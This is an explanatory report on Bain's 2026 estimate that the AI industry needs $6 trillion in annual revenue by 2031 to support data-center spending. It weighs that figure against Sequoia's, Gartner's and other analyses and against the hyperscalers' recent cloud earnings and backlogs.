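# Bain's estimate that AI needs $6 trillion a year in revenue to pay for its data centers

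## What Bain calculated and what the $6 trillion means

Most artificial intelligence runs in data centers, which are buildings full of specialized chips and the power, cooling and networking equipment that keep them working. Companies pay to build them before they know how much customers will spend on the result. On September 29, 2026, the management consultancy Bain & Company published an estimate that by 2031 the AI industry would need about $6 trillion in revenue every year to support the data centers now going up. Quinn (2026) set out the estimate in *New Innovation Is Required to Fund AI’s $6 Trillion Buildout*, a chapter of the firm's seventh annual Global Technology Report. Cooter (2026) summarized it on October 2 in *$6T in annual AI revenue needed to pay off data center investments*, a brief for Network World, an information-technology trade publication.

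In *Bain & Company Brainstorms Where The AI Revenue’s Gonna Come From*, the American political news site Talking Points Memo compares the $6 trillion with a forecast of worldwide spending on information technology in 2026. The research firm Gartner expects that spending to total just under $6.4 trillion, including devices, hardware, software and services. AI alone would need about that much revenue five years later.

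Capital spending, or capex, is money that a company spends on long-lived assets such as buildings, power equipment and chips, rather than on running costs such as electricity and wages. The hyperscalers are the largest builders of data centers, which Bain counts as Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. The capex-to-revenue ratio is one year's capital spending divided by the same year's revenue, so a company that sells $100 of services and spends $25 on buildings and equipment has a ratio of 25%. Bain divides capital spending by this ratio to estimate required revenue, the yearly sales needed to support the investment. The revenue gap is the required revenue minus the sales that Bain expects from AI uses it can identify today.

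### The calculation

Bain starts with an estimate that the world could be spending $1.5 trillion a year on AI infrastructure by 2031. According to an agency brief, Business Standard's *Bain* (2026), the sum covers new data centers and computing capacity, as well as upgrades to the networking equipment, memory and GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI work) already in place. The total therefore includes the cost of replacing equipment every few years as well as the cost of new construction. Most outlets wrote that spending "could reach" this level. A photo caption in The National's *AI industry needs to earn $6 trillion by 2031* (2026), a Bloomberg story, has "as much as $1.5 trillion", which would put the figure at the top of Bain's expectations.

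Bain expects the five hyperscalers to spend $780 billion on capex in 2026, nearly five times the level of three years earlier, according to *AI needs $6tn a year by 2031* (Dina, 2026), published on the technology site The Next Web. The 2031 figure is a little under twice the 2026 figure. The comparison is loose because the 2026 figure covers everything that five companies build, while the 2031 figure covers AI infrastructure worldwide.

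Then comes the ratio. Bain assumes that capital spending will run at about 25% of the AI industry's revenue, in line with trends among cloud providers, the companies that rent out computing over the internet. The fullest account of the chapter is in Chinese, on the financial site 金融界, in *贝恩最新研究：AI基建狂潮须6万亿美元年收入托底* (2026); there Bain's view of its own assumption is that 25% looks ambitious but is reasonable given how cloud providers have behaved. What follows is a single division:

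$1.5 trillion ÷ 0.25 = $6 trillion

Each dollar of capital spending therefore requires four dollars of sales, so raising or lowering the spending forecast by $100 billion raises or lowers the required revenue by $400 billion. Bain lists reasons why construction might fall behind, and if that holds spending down, the required revenue falls too. Free Press Journal's *AI Industry Needs $6 Trillion Annual Revenue By 2031* mentions shortages of transformers, electricity and water, and local opposition that delayed or blocked $68 billion of American projects in the June quarter.

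Against the $6 trillion Bain sets the revenue it can foresee from AI products of the kinds that people and companies already buy. It expects these to bring in $1.2 trillion to $1.8 trillion a year by 2031, most of it from businesses. The gap is then:

$6 trillion − $1.8 trillion = $4.2 trillion

$6 trillion − $1.2 trillion = $4.8 trillion

Most press accounts gave only the $4.2 trillion, which is the gap if existing uses do as well as Bain thinks they can. Open Magazine's *AI Needs $6 Trillion in Annual Revenue by 2031* gave both ends of the range, and Talking Points Memo used a figure near the middle, $4.5 trillion. Bain hopes the gap will be filled by advertising and search, autonomous machines, robots and simulations for industry, and new products. According to 金融界, Bain is relying on the new products for about $3 trillion, half of the total requirement.

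Bain had made the same calculation a year earlier. Bain's *$2 trillion in new revenue needed to fund AI’s scaling trend* (2025), a press release for the previous edition of the report, put the requirement at $2 trillion a year by 2030 and the shortfall at $800 billion. Data Centre Magazine's *The $800bn Gap* quoted David Crawford, who chairs the firm's global technology practice, as citing about $500 billion in capital expenditures and about $2 trillion in new revenue. Capital expenditures were therefore 25% of revenue, the same ratio as in the later edition. The required revenue tripled between the two editions because the spending figure tripled, for a date only one year later.

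The revenue that Bain could account for changed much less. In 2025 it was $1.2 trillion, including savings that companies would make by using AI. In 2026 it is $1.2 trillion to $1.8 trillion. Bain raised the requirement by $4 trillion in that year, so the gap grew by at least $3.4 trillion.

### What the figure measures

Bain calculated how much revenue the AI industry would need if the world spent $1.5 trillion a year on AI infrastructure and that spending took up a quarter of the industry's sales, a share Bain considers sustainable for a cloud business. The result, $6 trillion a year, is the revenue needed to meet that condition, not a prediction of what the industry will earn. Open Magazine made this point explicitly, although its summary for search engines mistakenly describes $1.2 trillion to $1.8 trillion as today's AI revenue, when that range is a projection for 2031.

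The $6 trillion is also a yearly figure. The industry would have to earn it in 2031 and again in 2032, for as long as it kept spending at that rate. Bain's title, "AI's $6 Trillion Buildout," sounds like the price of the construction, which happens to be about the same amount. Bain's data-center model, as Dina describes it, projects $5 trillion to $6.5 trillion of spending by 2030 on nearly 150 gigawatts of new capacity. (A gigawatt, or GW, is a unit of power used to measure the size of data centers; the largest AI sites, such as Meta's Prometheus in Ohio, are now near 1 GW.) That range is total spending over about five years, while the $6 trillion in the headlines is revenue for one year. A single year of sales would not cover the whole buildout, because revenue also has to cover other costs before any of it is profit.

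In the year Bain describes, customers pay $6 trillion, and the industry's capital spending equals $1.5 trillion of that revenue. The remaining $4.5 trillion has to cover electricity, staff, research, marketing, taxes and interest before the owners make any profit. Bain's ratio does not determine how much profit would be left.

The $6 trillion is the annual revenue needed to sustain ongoing spending on data centers, not to repay a debt that would eventually be cleared. Some of the companies may well borrow to build, but the split between loans and their own cash doesn't affect Bain's figure.

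To find out whether a data center pays for itself, an investor would instead start with what it cost and estimate its useful life, the number of years over which it can earn money. Accountants spread the cost over those years and call each year's share depreciation. Investors and lenders also want to earn a certain percentage on their money each year, called the required return. Depreciation and the required return add up to the capital charge, the amount the data center must earn each year to recover its cost and pay that return. Sales have to cover the capital charge as well as all running costs.

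Dina, Cooter and 金融界 all go through Bain's reasoning step by step, but none reports a depreciation schedule or a required return. In their accounts, the estimate depends entirely on the 25% ratio. A ratio from established cloud businesses may include some ordinary allowance for wear and profit, but it doesn't show how long Bain expects a chip to last or what return it thinks investors should get. If two AI industries each spent $1.5 trillion a year, one with chips that last three years and the other with chips that last ten, Bain's division would give $6 trillion for both, though an investor would judge them very differently.

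It is also unclear whose sales Bain is adding up. Dina writes that capital spending runs at 25% of industry revenue. Cooter puts the hyperscalers' capital spending at 25% of revenue and derives the size of the AI market from that. The two measures can differ. When a bank buys an AI service from a software firm, and the software firm rents the computing from a hyperscaler, part of the bank's payment counts toward both companies' sales. If Bain means only what final customers pay, $6 trillion is a harder target than if it means every AI company's sales added together.

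### How the press described it

Bain's chapter uses "fund" in its title and "justify" in its one-line summary: "To justify the investment, AI must do more than boost productivity". Most headlines used similar wording. Business Standard, The National, Open Magazine and Free Press Journal used "justify", and Dina used "pay for".

Network World's "pay off" is a little worse, because it suggests a loan, and Bain's calculation doesn't include one. The brief under the headline is sound. Cooter gives the hyperscalers' spending, the $1.5 trillion, the 25% and the gap, and doesn't claim that the revenue would pay off any debt. But someone who read only the headline could reasonably think that the industry owes $6 trillion, or that one good year would cover the whole cost.

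TechRadar went much further, turning a condition into an ultimatum in the headline of Udinmwen (2026), *Generate $6 trillion in annual revenue or face a major collapse*. Neither Bain's summary of the chapter nor the remarks by Crawford that the press quoted mention a collapse. One of the milder titles TechRadar gave the article for search engines and social media refers to "a huge revenue gap", which is a fair description. The headline also claims that AI data center costs are doubling every 12 months. Bain's report uses a narrower figure from the research group Epoch AI, which is that the *largest* AI data centers double in size and cost about every 12 to 16 months. That rate describes record-breaking sites, and AI data center costs in general need not rise as fast.

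金融界 also presented the chapter as a warning, of a more measured kind. If the revenue does not appear, it wrote, the spending will run into a financing risk, because demand may not arrive in time to carry it. This is an inference too, but a short one from things Crawford has said. The commentator at Talking Points Memo, for his or her part, was struck by the tone. Bain plainly has nothing against capitalism or AI, the post observed, and yet its conclusions "aren't that far from" those of people who think the spending insane. (The post also misprints one of Bain's estimates, giving the new revenue from search and advertising in millions. Bain has $100 billion to $200 billion, or more.)

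### What Bain argues

In the introduction to Bain's *Technology Report 2026* (2026), subtitled "AI—the most consequential technology of our lifetimes", Crawford treats funding the buildout as a problem for the industry to solve. Bain does not advise anyone to stop building. Crawford writes that last year companies were asking where the return on investment was and where to run pilot projects. He says they now face harder questions, and the first he names is how to fund the buildout.

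In a statement that Dina quotes, he complained that "the debate today is fixated on employee productivity" and said the infrastructure needs trillions in new revenue beyond productivity gains. Most of the revenue that Bain can identify comes from helping companies do existing work with less labor or in less time: writing software, selling, answering customers and running IT systems. Together with consumer products, that gets the industry to 30% of the requirement at best. According to 金融界, Bain sees productivity as only the first benefit to appear. The rest of the revenue would have to come from a wave of innovation that, in words that Free Press Journal quotes, will "dwarf what mobile and cloud unlocked". Crawford's introduction puts the same idea more grandly, saying that "superintelligence should be used for superhuman endeavors".

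Crawford is an optimist, but he concedes that companies are building AI infrastructure well ahead of demand. He says that paying for it would take about one additional percentage point of world economic growth every year. Press accounts don't give Bain's reasons for that number, but it can be roughly checked. The world economy produces somewhat more than $100 trillion a year, so an extra point of growth in each of five years would add something over $5 trillion to annual output. That is close enough to the required revenue to suggest that Crawford is stating the same requirement in different units, although gross domestic product counts only the value each business adds, while revenue counts everything it sells. His version gives a better idea of the size of the requirement than the $6 trillion does. If he is right, the industry could not reach the target just by taking sales from other industries,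 and the world economy would have to grow noticeably faster.

The chapter also notes, according to 金融界, that the market value of hardware and semiconductor companies grew by an average of 24% a year between 2020 and 2026, while that of software companies grew by 6%. Investors have favored the companies that sell equipment to data center builders over those that would have to sell much of what runs on it, although share prices are an imperfect guide to sales.

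Bain has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells advice to companies in the markets it is writing about. Its website lists automotive, aerospace and defense, health care and industrial machinery among its client industries, and in the chapter it looks for the missing revenue in many of the same places, such as self-driving vehicles, robots and simulations for manufacturers, and drug discovery. Three weeks earlier, Bain made a parallel case to corporate managers in *AI puts $4.7 trillion of profits at stake* (2026), arguing that 75% of the opportunity and disruption from AI lies beyond productivity gains, in innovation and in shifts between competitors. A manager who accepts that has a reason to hire strategy consultants as well as buy software.

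Bain's interest is more relevant to its proposed remedy than to the division, which anyone can redo with other inputs. Bain holds spending at $1.5 trillion, asks what new revenue could support it, and concludes that companies must innovate. Companies could also close the gap by building less. At Bain's ratio, the $1.2 trillion to $1.8 trillion in revenue that it expects from existing kinds of AI products would support capital spending of $300 billion to $450 billion a year. The five hyperscalers are already spending well above that in 2026, though they have other businesses to draw on.

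## The case that spending has outrun any likely revenue

Bain took the spending as given and looked for revenue that could cover it. Others have concluded from the same gap between spending and revenue that the industry is building too much. David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, has been making that argument the longest. He has published the same short calculation four times since 2023, each time with a larger result.

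### Cahn's two doublings

In September 2023 Cahn, in *AI’s $200B Question*, asked who would end up paying for the chips that Nvidia, the dominant maker of GPUs, was selling. Nvidia was on course for about $50 billion of GPU sales a year. Cahn assumed that each dollar spent on a GPU requires roughly another dollar to run it in a data center, which brought the bill to $100 billion. The business that uses the GPU, perhaps a startup with an AI product, needs to make money as well. Cahn gave it a margin of 50%, so that computing takes up half of its sales, and the sales must be twice the cost:

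$50 billion × 2 × 2 = $200 billion

Cahn compared this with deliberately generous guesses about revenue. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was earning about $1 billion a year. He assumed $10 billion each for Microsoft, Google, Meta and Apple, and $5 billion each for six other companies, including Oracle, Tencent and Tesla. The total was $71 billion, and he called the shortfall a "$125B+ hole".

He repeated the exercise in June 2024, in Sequoia's *AI's $600B Question*, and the revenue gap had grown to $500 billion. *AI's $1.5T Question*, from July 2026, is the latest version (Cahn, 2026). Dividing his last two results by four gives the Nvidia sales they imply.

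| Date | Nvidia's yearly data-center sales | Required lifetime revenue |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | $50 billion | $200 billion |
| June 2024 | $150 billion | $600 billion |
| June 2025 | about $210 billion | $840 billion |
| July 2026 | about $375 billion | $1.5 trillion |

Each figure is the lifetime revenue that one year's purchases must bring in over all the years they run, so the four can be added together. Cahn puts the total since ChatGPT's launch at roughly $3 trillion. Reporters have often missed this distinction. Jacobs, in *Big Tech needs to generate $600 billion in annual revenue*, turned the 2024 figure into a yearly one. Fernholz, in *openai loses top exec fidji simo*, an edition of the StrictlyVC newsletter, described the $1.5 trillion as spending, though the spending is about half that. Cahn checks his result by doubling the roughly $750 billion that most forecasters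 expect the hyperscalers to spend on data centers in 2026.

The two doublings have changed meaning. In 2023 the first stood for energy, and the second left out any profit for the cloud companies. Cahn said that including it would raise the requirement. Now the first covers everything in a data center besides the chips, and the second has to provide a margin for both the hyperscaler and the AI product company. The same multiplier of four therefore covers more, which makes the test a little easier to pass. Cahn thinks the Nvidia version will increasingly underestimate the revenue needed, because memory prices have soared and Google and others now install chips of their own design, which Nvidia's sales don't include.

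### How well the method holds up

Cahn exaggerated the gap by comparing the revenue data centers must earn over their lifetime with a single year's sales. Data centers bought in 2026 will earn most of their revenue in later years. Tomasz Tunguz's *The 12x Bet on AI* (2026) does a similar calculation on an annual basis. It spreads $431 billion of AI capex over five years ($86 billion a year) and adds 5% interest ($22 billion), for a yearly cost of $108 billion. At a gross margin of 60%, covering that cost takes $180 billion of revenue a year.

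Over five years that is $900 billion. Cahn's doubling, applied to the same $431 billion, gives $862 billion. The two totals nearly agree, although Cahn's is about five times Tunguz's annual figure. Tunguz still found a large gap, because he put the hyperscalers' AI revenue at $35 billion, about a twelfth of what they were spending.

Spreading the cost helps less when companies buy more every year. Spreading each of Cahn's four figures over five years gives yearly requirements of $40 billion, $120 billion, $168 billion and $300 billion, which together come to about $630 billion a year once all of those data centers are running. That is much less than $1.5 trillion, but still several times what the leading AI developers were taking in when Cahn wrote. Anthropic was rumored to be at $60 billion in annualized revenue, and OpenAI had reported $20 billion the previous November.

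If spending stopped growing, the revenue required each year would keep rising until it equaled the lifetime revenue required from one year's purchases. Cahn's method can be compared with Bain's at that point. Cahn's method requires two dollars of sales for each dollar of capex, while Bain's requires four. On Bain's forecast of $1.5 trillion in spending, Cahn's method would require $3 trillion a year. That is half of Bain's figure, although Cahn is the more famous skeptic and Bain wants the building to continue. It is still well above the $1.2 trillion to $1.8 trillion that Bain expects from existing kinds of AI products.

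The 50% margin is also open to question. 赵's *知名PE合伙人斯坦福授课* reports that Apoorv Agrawal of the investment firm Altimeter told a Stanford class that companies selling AI applications have gross margins between 0% and 30%. If the whole chain above the data center earned margins in that range, customers would have to pay $750 billion to $1.07 trillion to cover the 2026 spending, rather than $1.5 trillion. That would pay for the hardware but leave little return for investors in the applications.

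Tunguz concedes a more serious omission in a footnote. Neither calculation counts the chips that companies use internally, for example to improve search results or recommendations. The resulting revenue isn't labeled as AI, but it could be a large part of the return for Google and Meta.

Cahn's record as a forecaster is mixed. In 2023 he wrote that GPU capacity was "getting overbuilt", and in 2024 that the chip shortage had largely ended and stockpiles were growing. Critics compared GPUs to railroads, which looked extravagant until trains and towns arrived. Cahn partly agreed, but replied that the owner of the only track between two cities can set its price, whereas anyone with money can open another data center and rent out GPUs by the hour. He argued that competition should therefore drive prices down toward the cost of running the GPUs. GPUs also become outdated faster than track because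 manufacturers keep improving them.

Two years later, investors at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz described a shortage. According to 董's *顶尖风投a16z*, they said suppliers had booked out key components through 2028 and GPU prices had risen again after falling. They had a strong reason to stress the shortage, because they were launching a fund for AI infrastructure. A month earlier, the newsletter that carried Fernholz's piece had also summarized a TechCrunch article about falling GPU prices. Still, chips selling out three years after someone called them overbuilt counts against his timing.

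Revenue has also done better than Cahn feared. Between 2023 and 2026, his estimate of the revenue required rose to seven and a half times its original level, while OpenAI's revenue alone rose from about $1 billion to $13 billion for 2025. Cahn wrote in 2026 that AI coding tools offer a clearer way to make data centers pay than any he could see at the start, and that readers should "stand in awe" of Anthropic's growth. But revenue started from a very small base, and the amount required has risen by far more dollars than actual revenue has.

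Cahn expects overbuilding to make computing cheap. That would be good for startups, which his firm, Sequoia, invests in, and bad for whoever financed the data centers. He isn't arguing that AI will fail.

### Gartner's cumulative gap

Gartner reached a bleaker conclusion on October 14, 2026, two weeks after Bain's chapter appeared. Gartner (2026) warned that more than $3.5 trillion of the investment could be impaired by the end of 2030 if AI providers keep spending at their current pace. *AI infrastructure spending* (Dina, 2026) explains that an asset is impaired when it can no longer earn back its cost, and its owner must then write down its value.

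Gartner expects AI providers to spend nearly $1 trillion on infrastructure in 2026 and another $6 trillion from 2027 through 2030. Gibson (2026) reports in *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment* that the owners of AI data centers would need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover announced capital spending, the cost of financing it and a 12% return on invested capital, which Gartner assumes is the required return. Gartner can attribute at most $3.6 trillion of revenue from businesses and consumers to AI data centers over the same period, which leaves a shortfall of $4.9 trillion.

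Only part of what customers pay for AI counts toward the $3.6 trillion. Most companies founded to sell AI own little hardware, so Gartner expects less than half of AI revenue to go to providers with significant infrastructure. *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself* (Hong, 2026) reports that Gartner expects revenue from AI software, services and consumer products to reach $4.4 trillion by 2030, with no more than 30% of it booked against the underlying investment. Hong does not specify whether the $4.4 trillion covers one year or several. Thirty percent of it is $1.3 trillion, which is too small to be the five-year total but plausible for 2030 alone. If that reading is right, Gartner expects customers to spend far more on AI than Bain does, and is pessimistic mostly because it expects so little of that money to reach data center owners.

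(Gartner also publishes a much larger number that is easy to mistake for AI revenue. In May, in *Gartner Forecasts Worldwide AI Spending to Grow 47% in 2026*, Gartner (2026) put this year's AI spending at $2.59 trillion. Over 45% of that market is infrastructure such as servers and chips, so much of the total is the investment itself rather than income to pay for it.)

*AI Infrastructure Faces $3.5T Impairment by 2030* (Hart, 2026) reports a gap of $4.9 trillion from Gartner and one of $4.2 trillion from Bain. The two are not directly comparable because they cover different periods. Gartner's gap builds up over about five years, an average of roughly $1 trillion a year, while Bain's is for 2031 alone, which makes Bain's more than four times as large per year.

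Gartner forecasts more spending than Bain does, with annual AI capex approaching $2 trillion by 2030, according to Hong. The two revenue estimates differ because Gartner's requires about $1.20 in revenue for each dollar invested, while Bain's requires $4. Gartner's ratio is lower largely because it counts only what data center owners must collect, and only by 2030. Bain's has to cover the rest of a cloud company's costs as well, and perhaps the sales of AI companies that own no data centers.

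Gartner's cutoff date is the weakest part of its method. The $8.5 trillion is $1.5 trillion more than the planned spending, so owners would have to recover everything they spend, plus a return, by the end of 2030. About a quarter of that spending would come in 2030. For a data center that opened that autumn, the comparison would include the full cost but only a few months of sales, even though the chips would have years of use left. Gartner expects the 12% return at the end of 2032 at the earliest. That delay might be merely disappointing for a long-lived building, but it is worse for chips. Will Sommer, the Gartner analyst who presented the findings, argues that most companies renting out AI computing won't recover their investment before a new generation replaces their current chips.

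Smaller doubts about the $8.5 trillion suggest it could be too high or too low. Analysts ordinarily calculate return on invested capital before deducting interest, so requiring both a 12% return and financing costs may count some of the financing costs twice. But Gartner's list of what the revenue must cover doesn't mention electricity or staff. If Gartner left them out, the true requirement is higher.

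Gartner therefore advises companies that build products on AI to plan for fewer suppliers. It predicts that more than 80% of neoclouds, the specialist firms that rent out AI computing, will lose their independence by 2030. Cooter (2026), in *AI datacenter capex will far exceed forecast revenue through 2030*, writes that Gartner and Bain cover slightly different ground but agree that much of the investment will never make a return. That is a fair summary of Gartner, but Bain made a different and perhaps almost as worrying claim, that the return depends on products that don't exist yet.

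### Building before the products exist

In a post on Bain's estimate, Talking Points Memo founder Josh Marshall added up the markets that Bain can already see emerging, $200 billion to $400 billion from consumers and $1 trillion to $1.4 trillion from businesses. He noted that the rest would have to come from what he called a crash course in innovation. Marshall is a political journalist and offers no estimate of his own, but his post shows that a skeptic needs to add little to Bain's figures.

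Marshall overstates one point when he writes that AI must become a $6 trillion market to keep up with *current* levels of capital spending. Bain's figure is based on spending in 2031, which would be nearly twice as high. At Bain's ratio, the $780 billion that the five hyperscalers are spending in 2026 would require about $3.1 trillion in revenue.

Cahn, Gartner and Marshall disagree about the size of the problem, but they share a claim that is narrower than "AI is a bubble". Companies are committing money now to data centers that can pay for themselves only if customers buy far more AI than they do today, much of it in forms that nobody yet sells, and the chips lose value in the meantime. Bain expects existing kinds of AI products to bring in at most 30% of the $6 trillion, which supports most of this claim. EconoTimes' *Gartner Sees at Least $4.9 Trillion Gap in AI Revenue* (2026) reported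 on October 25 that Elon Musk, who builds data centers himself, had voiced a related worry about "stranded compute".

The customers may still appear. Pat Grady, another partner at Sequoia, told a college investment committee in late September that he measures AI's opportunity against the $10 trillion to $20 trillion market for services rather than the $650 billion market for software, according to *Sequoia's Private AI Briefing* (Beliūnas, 2026). Against a market that large, $6 trillion a year no longer looks absurd, although the market's size shows only the most that AI companies could earn from it.

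Martin Casado, one of the Andreessen Horowitz investors, answered more directly that telecom companies buried huge amounts of optical fiber on speculation during the internet boom, and much of it went unused. Today, he said, practically every GPU has a buyer before it is made. That is good evidence that the chips won't sit in a warehouse. But the buyers are largely the cloud companies and AI developers whose judgment is in dispute, and Cahn's question in 2023 was about those buyers' own customers, "the customer's customer".

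Fernholz reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist of the asset manager Apollo, found Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon all predicting a steep rise in free cash flow, the cash left over after capital spending, in 2028. Outsiders will be able to check those predictions then. But free cash flow can also rise because a company has stopped building, so a rise in 2028 would settle the argument only if capital spending had not fallen.

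## The case that the investment can pay for itself

Defenders of the buildout argue that sales have grown faster than almost anyone forecast, that customers are waiting for access to existing computing power, and that companies can build less if sales disappoint. None of these arguments requires AI to be earning trillions of dollars already, and an investor could accept any one of them while doubting the other two.

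### Forecasts that were too low

The best evidence on growth comes from *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Benjamin Todd had argued in an article in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, and critics said it repeated company hype. The new article, from October 2026, compares 18 months of forecasts, including Todd's own, with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and not by much. A forecaster who assumed that what they promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have done well.

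Most of the missed forecasts were about what AI can do. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, Todd expected a score of 32% by the end of 2026, which was more bullish than most. Models reached 40% a year early and 94% by September. More than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd says AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

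The revenue forecasts matter more here, and they were also too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July. *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely fast AI progress, projected that the largest AI company would have revenue of $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic's was about $65 billion, or 70% more. Yet Todd reports that events overall have moved only 70% to 90% as fast as in that scenario. Customers have apparently been willing to pay more for AI of a given ability than even enthusiasts expected, which is the most encouraging finding in Todd's review for data center owners.

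The early misses don't show that today's forecasts are also too low. Todd attributes them to two errors, one of which was giving too much weight to a return to the slower pace of progress before 2024. Todd had corrected both by the end of 2025, and the later forecasts were more accurate. In September 2026, when it could already see the surge in sales, Bain estimated that existing kinds of AI products would bring in $1.2 trillion to $1.8 trillion a year. Even if that estimate is too low by the same proportion as *AI 2027* was, those products would bring in about $2.1 trillion to $3.1 trillion a year, at most about half of the $6 trillion.

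There are signs that forecasters are no longer underestimating AI revenue. Todd's median forecast was that the leading AI companies would reach $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026. Todd concedes that this may prove too high, and it is the only one of Todd's forecasts that might. Todd and most other forecasters also correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now. The lack of a large effect on output is a problem for Bain's David Crawford, who thinks that paying for the buildout would take an extra percentage point of world growth every year.

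Sales also still have to grow by much more than they have so far. To get from $100 billion in July 2026 to $6 trillion in mid-2031, they would have to grow 60-fold in five years, or multiply by about 2.3 every year. The whole industry earns more than OpenAI and Anthropic do, so its required growth is somewhat slower. But a company with small sales can double them by winning over early customers, while later doublings have to come out of much larger budgets.

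### A slow payback

Some optimists accept that revenue will trail spending for years but argue that the investment will still pay off. SiliconANGLE's *AI factories face a long payback period but trillions in upside* (2025) presents a model by theCUBE Research, which in November 2025 projected nearly $4 trillion of capital spending on AI data centers by 2030 and just under $2 trillion of cumulative revenue. It expected data center operators and AI model developers to need a decade or more to break even, but projected that by the mid-2030s the gains would far exceed the original investment.

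The analysts explained the delay with the productivity J-curve, which the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson proposed. A business that adopts a technology such as electricity or computing must first retrain its staff and reorganize its work. Its measured productivity dips because it spends more while producing little extra, and the benefits come later. Brynjolfsson told theCUBE that electricity took about 30 years to produce a big boom. For AI, the analysts blamed poor company data and a shortage of finished products, and noted that businesses with their own clusters of 1,000 or more GPUs often used less than 30% of that capacity.

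They put the crossover at about 2032 "on a run-rate basis". That most likely means the year in which annual revenue overtakes annual spending, because they forecast revenue of $780 billion in 2030 and total data-center spending of about $1 trillion in 2031. Owners would still have to recover the accumulated shortfall of some $2 trillion after that. The model also compares capital spending with revenue rather than profit, so electricity and staff costs would delay payback further.

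Both AI revenue and spending have since grown faster than the analysts projected. They expected Google and Anthropic together to earn about $130 billion from AI in 2030, and on Todd's figures Anthropic alone was at half that in September 2026. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the spending plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft for 2026 and gets $720 billion to $740 billion, with $1 trillion likely in 2027. Those four companies could therefore reach in 2027 the total that the analysts projected for the whole world in 2031, although some of their spending is not on data centers.

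Gartner's October 2026 forecast, which can serve as a rough update, projects about $7 trillion of spending from 2026 through 2030 and at most $3.6 trillion of revenue for data center owners. The definitions differ, but revenue covers about half of spending in both forecasts. Nearly a year of unexpectedly fast sales growth has raised the figures without clearly bringing payback closer.

### Customers are waiting for capacity

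The companies building the data centers say they can't keep up with demand. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) quotes Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, telling analysts in late October that "we still have demand that exceeds supply". Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that Amazon installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers "are gobbling it up" (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). He had said earlier that customers had booked the capacity of Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), for the rest of 2026 and most of 2027 (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon earnings preview*).

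Contracts support these remarks. A cloud company's backlog is the value of services that customers have signed up for but the company hasn't yet delivered. Microsoft's commercial backlog was $677 billion, up 73% from a year earlier, according to *FY27 Q1*, its earnings release for the July to September quarter. 鲍, in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, puts Amazon's AWS backlog at $578 billion, at least double the figure a year earlier. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported $567.7 billion, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*.

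| Company | Cloud revenue, July–September 2026 | Growth in a year | Backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $63.9 billion | 30% (Azure, its computing service: 48%) | $677 billion |
| Amazon | $46.0 billion | 39% | $578 billion |
| Alphabet | $30.7 billion | 103% | $568 billion |

The three backlogs total about $1.8 trillion, roughly three times what the same companies plan to spend on capex in 2026. Part of that is unrelated to AI, because Microsoft's figure includes ordinary software subscriptions, and customers will pay the total over several years. Even the full amount is less than a third of the revenue Bain's calculation requires in 2031 alone.

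Profits have risen along with sales. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) reports that Google Cloud's quarterly operating income rose from $3.6 billion to $11.1 billion, and its operating margin from about 24% to 36%. At AWS, operating income rose from $11.4 billion to $17.8 billion, a margin of about 39%, according to Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026). Operating income is what remains after running costs and depreciation, so these businesses are more than covering the yearly cost of the equipment they now use. These results are stronger evidence than executives' statements about demand. However, companies start to depreciate a data center only when it goes into service, so the margins don't yet include depreciation on sites still under construction.

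Jassy expects AWS to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028 and to become a trillion-dollar business in five to ten years. Amazon (2026) put the division's annualized revenue at $184 billion. At 40% a year, AWS would reach about $990 billion in five years, so hitting the early end of Jassy's range would require the pace he predicts for two years to last for five. AWS would then supply about a sixth of Bain's $6 trillion in 2031, including revenue from its ordinary cloud business. Jassy argues that this revenue should count because customers who buy AI from AWS also buy more storage, networking and conventional computing.

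Executives have good reason to describe their customers as eager when they are asking investors for money. Amazon's free cash flow over the past 12 months was minus $42.4 billion, down from $14.8 billion a year earlier, and Jassy had to persuade shareholders that "we can fund this plan". Alphabet's capex in the quarter was 121% of the cash its operations brought in. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company also sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes. Not all investors were convinced. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% the day after it reported that cloud revenue had doubled, though slower growth in its search business was a large part of the reason.

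Companies can't easily invent the revenue and backlog they report to regulators, so the more serious doubt is about who their customers are. OpenAI alone paid Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter, according to dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026), though the site uses AI to prepare its articles, so this figure should be treated with some caution. At that rate, OpenAI would pay Microsoft $40 billion a year. If Anthropic was earning the $60 billion a year that Cahn had heard rumored in July, Todd's $100 billion for both companies leaves about $40 billion for OpenAI. The dates don't match exactly, but OpenAI would be paying one supplier about as much as it was taking in from all its customers. Investors would have to pay for its other suppliers and its staff.

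Some of those investors are also the suppliers. Microsoft adjusts its published profits for its investments in OpenAI, and Amazon booked a gain of $9.5 billion on its investments in Anthropic in the third quarter of 2025. Google also part-owns one of the customers in Alphabet's backlog, a joint venture called Crux AI, whose contract is worth $16.8 billion, according to Rijo, or only 3% of the backlog. An AI developer that signs a contract commits to pay, but it can keep that commitment only while its sales grow or investors keep financing it, so a large backlog may be another form of the same bet on future demand.

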